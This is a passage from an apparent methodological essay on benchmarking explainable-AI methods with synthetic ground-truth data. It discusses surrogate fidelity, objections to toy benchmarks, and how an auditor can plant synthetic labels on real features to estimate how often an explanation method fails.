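Fidelity was almost the same for the middle and highest incomes, but the network predicted better than its surrogate for the middle incomes and worse for the highest. The explanation did not fail, since it described the network equally well in both ranges. But steady fidelity is not evidence that the network still works. The network's error increased by almost 80%, which would have warned anyone who knew the real prices.

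The result for the lowest incomes looks more like a hidden failure, because the network's error rose by only 6% while the surrogate's fidelity fell by more than half. Eshbaugh attributes this fall to the network behaving less linearly there. But fidelity is calculated relative to the variance of the predictions. If the predicted prices for low-income areas are close together, the same absolute mismatch produces a lower fidelity, so part of the fall may come from how fidelity is calculated.

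Even a graded series on real data can be impossible to interpret without a ground truth. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise pneumonia from 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 chest X-rays. They conclude that explanations become less reliable with less data. But their faithfulness score for Grad-CAM was 0.0064 with 50 images and 0.0003 with 1,000, which suggests the opposite. As they note, the models trained on more images were so confident (0.9999 on average) that hiding the important pixels barely changed the output. The score would then be near zero however good the explanation was. Adding artificial lesions to the X-rays would have provided a ground truth that does not depend on the model's confidence.

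### Objections to toy data

Critics can argue that synthetic tests are too strict. *OpenXAI* (2022) points out that a benchmark may count a correct explanation as wrong if the model ignores the planted features. Designers can answer this objection by reassigning labels or building the model by hand. However, hand-built models can exaggerate failures, as with the DeepLIFT bug that *XAI-Units* found.

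Others object that toy data are too simple. *XAI-Units* replies that its purpose is to test methods under controlled conditions, not to replicate the real world. This is a good answer when a method fails the test. If it cannot explain a weighted sum of three features, its defenders have to explain why it should do better with 300. But a method that passes could still fail with 300 features, because they may bring problems that the three did not have. Designers can partly meet the objection by making the model's task more complex in steps, as Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) did in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*.

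Synthetic data are not always easier than real data. The features in SynthSAEBench may overlap more than those in a real language model, and the moving Tetris pieces were unusually conspicuous. A failure on such data shows a limit of the method, but that limit may never come up in real data.

Each benchmark favours one definition of importance, and this is the hardest objection to answer. B-ReX did best on Boolean formulas when the ground truth was the quantity it estimates, and the pattern method did best when the ground truth was a statistical relation to the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) openly adopts the model-based standard, which makes its definition clear, but a method designed for the data-based standard may still be scored unfairly.

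Designers can reduce the dispute by including features that are unimportant under both definitions. If a column is independent of everything else and the model provably ignores it, no common definition justifies giving it a high score. A high score for such a column is stronger evidence against a method than a high score for a suppressor, where the definitions disagree.

### Placing a real dataset on the scale

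To use a difficulty curve, an auditor has to estimate where the real data lie on it. Some properties of the data are easy to measure. Predicting each feature from all the others shows how redundant it is, and comparing an additive model with one that allows interactions shows roughly how much the interactions matter. Other properties, such as the share of wrong labels, are usually unknown.

Small tables can make the data look harder than they are. The malnutrition study in Madagascar had 83 features and 253 records. Even if all the features were independent, the largest of their 3,403 pairwise correlations would typically be about 0.23 by chance.

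The auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the real features and making only the label synthetic. For example, a bank's auditor could choose a few columns, write a rule that turns them into a label, and add enough noise to match the accuracy of the bank's own model. They would then train the same type of model, confirm that it relies on the chosen columns, and check whether the explanation identifies them. Because the features are real, the auditor doesn't have to imitate their correlations. But the bank's real rule is still unknown, so the auditor should repeat the test with many rules, including some with interactions and some that use the most redundant columns.

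Suppose the explanation method ranks a wrong column first for 20 of 200 planted rules. The failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15%. The auditor may claim that, with this table and type of model, the method ranked a wrong column first for about one planted rule in ten. It would be wrong to tell customers that their explanations have a 90% chance of being right, because the bank's model may have learned a rule unlike most of the planted ones.

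The average can also hide differences between rules. If all 20 failures came from the 40 rules that used highly redundant columns, the failure rate would be 50% for those rules and zero for the rest. The auditor should then report both rates and warn readers about any explanation that ranks a highly redundant column first.

Liu and colleagues recommend following synthetic tests with human trials on real data. These trials can show whether explanations help people make better decisions, but they cannot replace the labels planted in the synthetic data.

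The auditor's estimate applies only to particular records at a particular time. In the housing data, the surrogate's fidelity was much lower for one income group, which suggests testing subgroups separately. In the fraud data, the distributions of 54 to 70% of the features had changed significantly in each later period. An auditor of such a system would have to repeat the planted-label test on recent records before renewing the claim.
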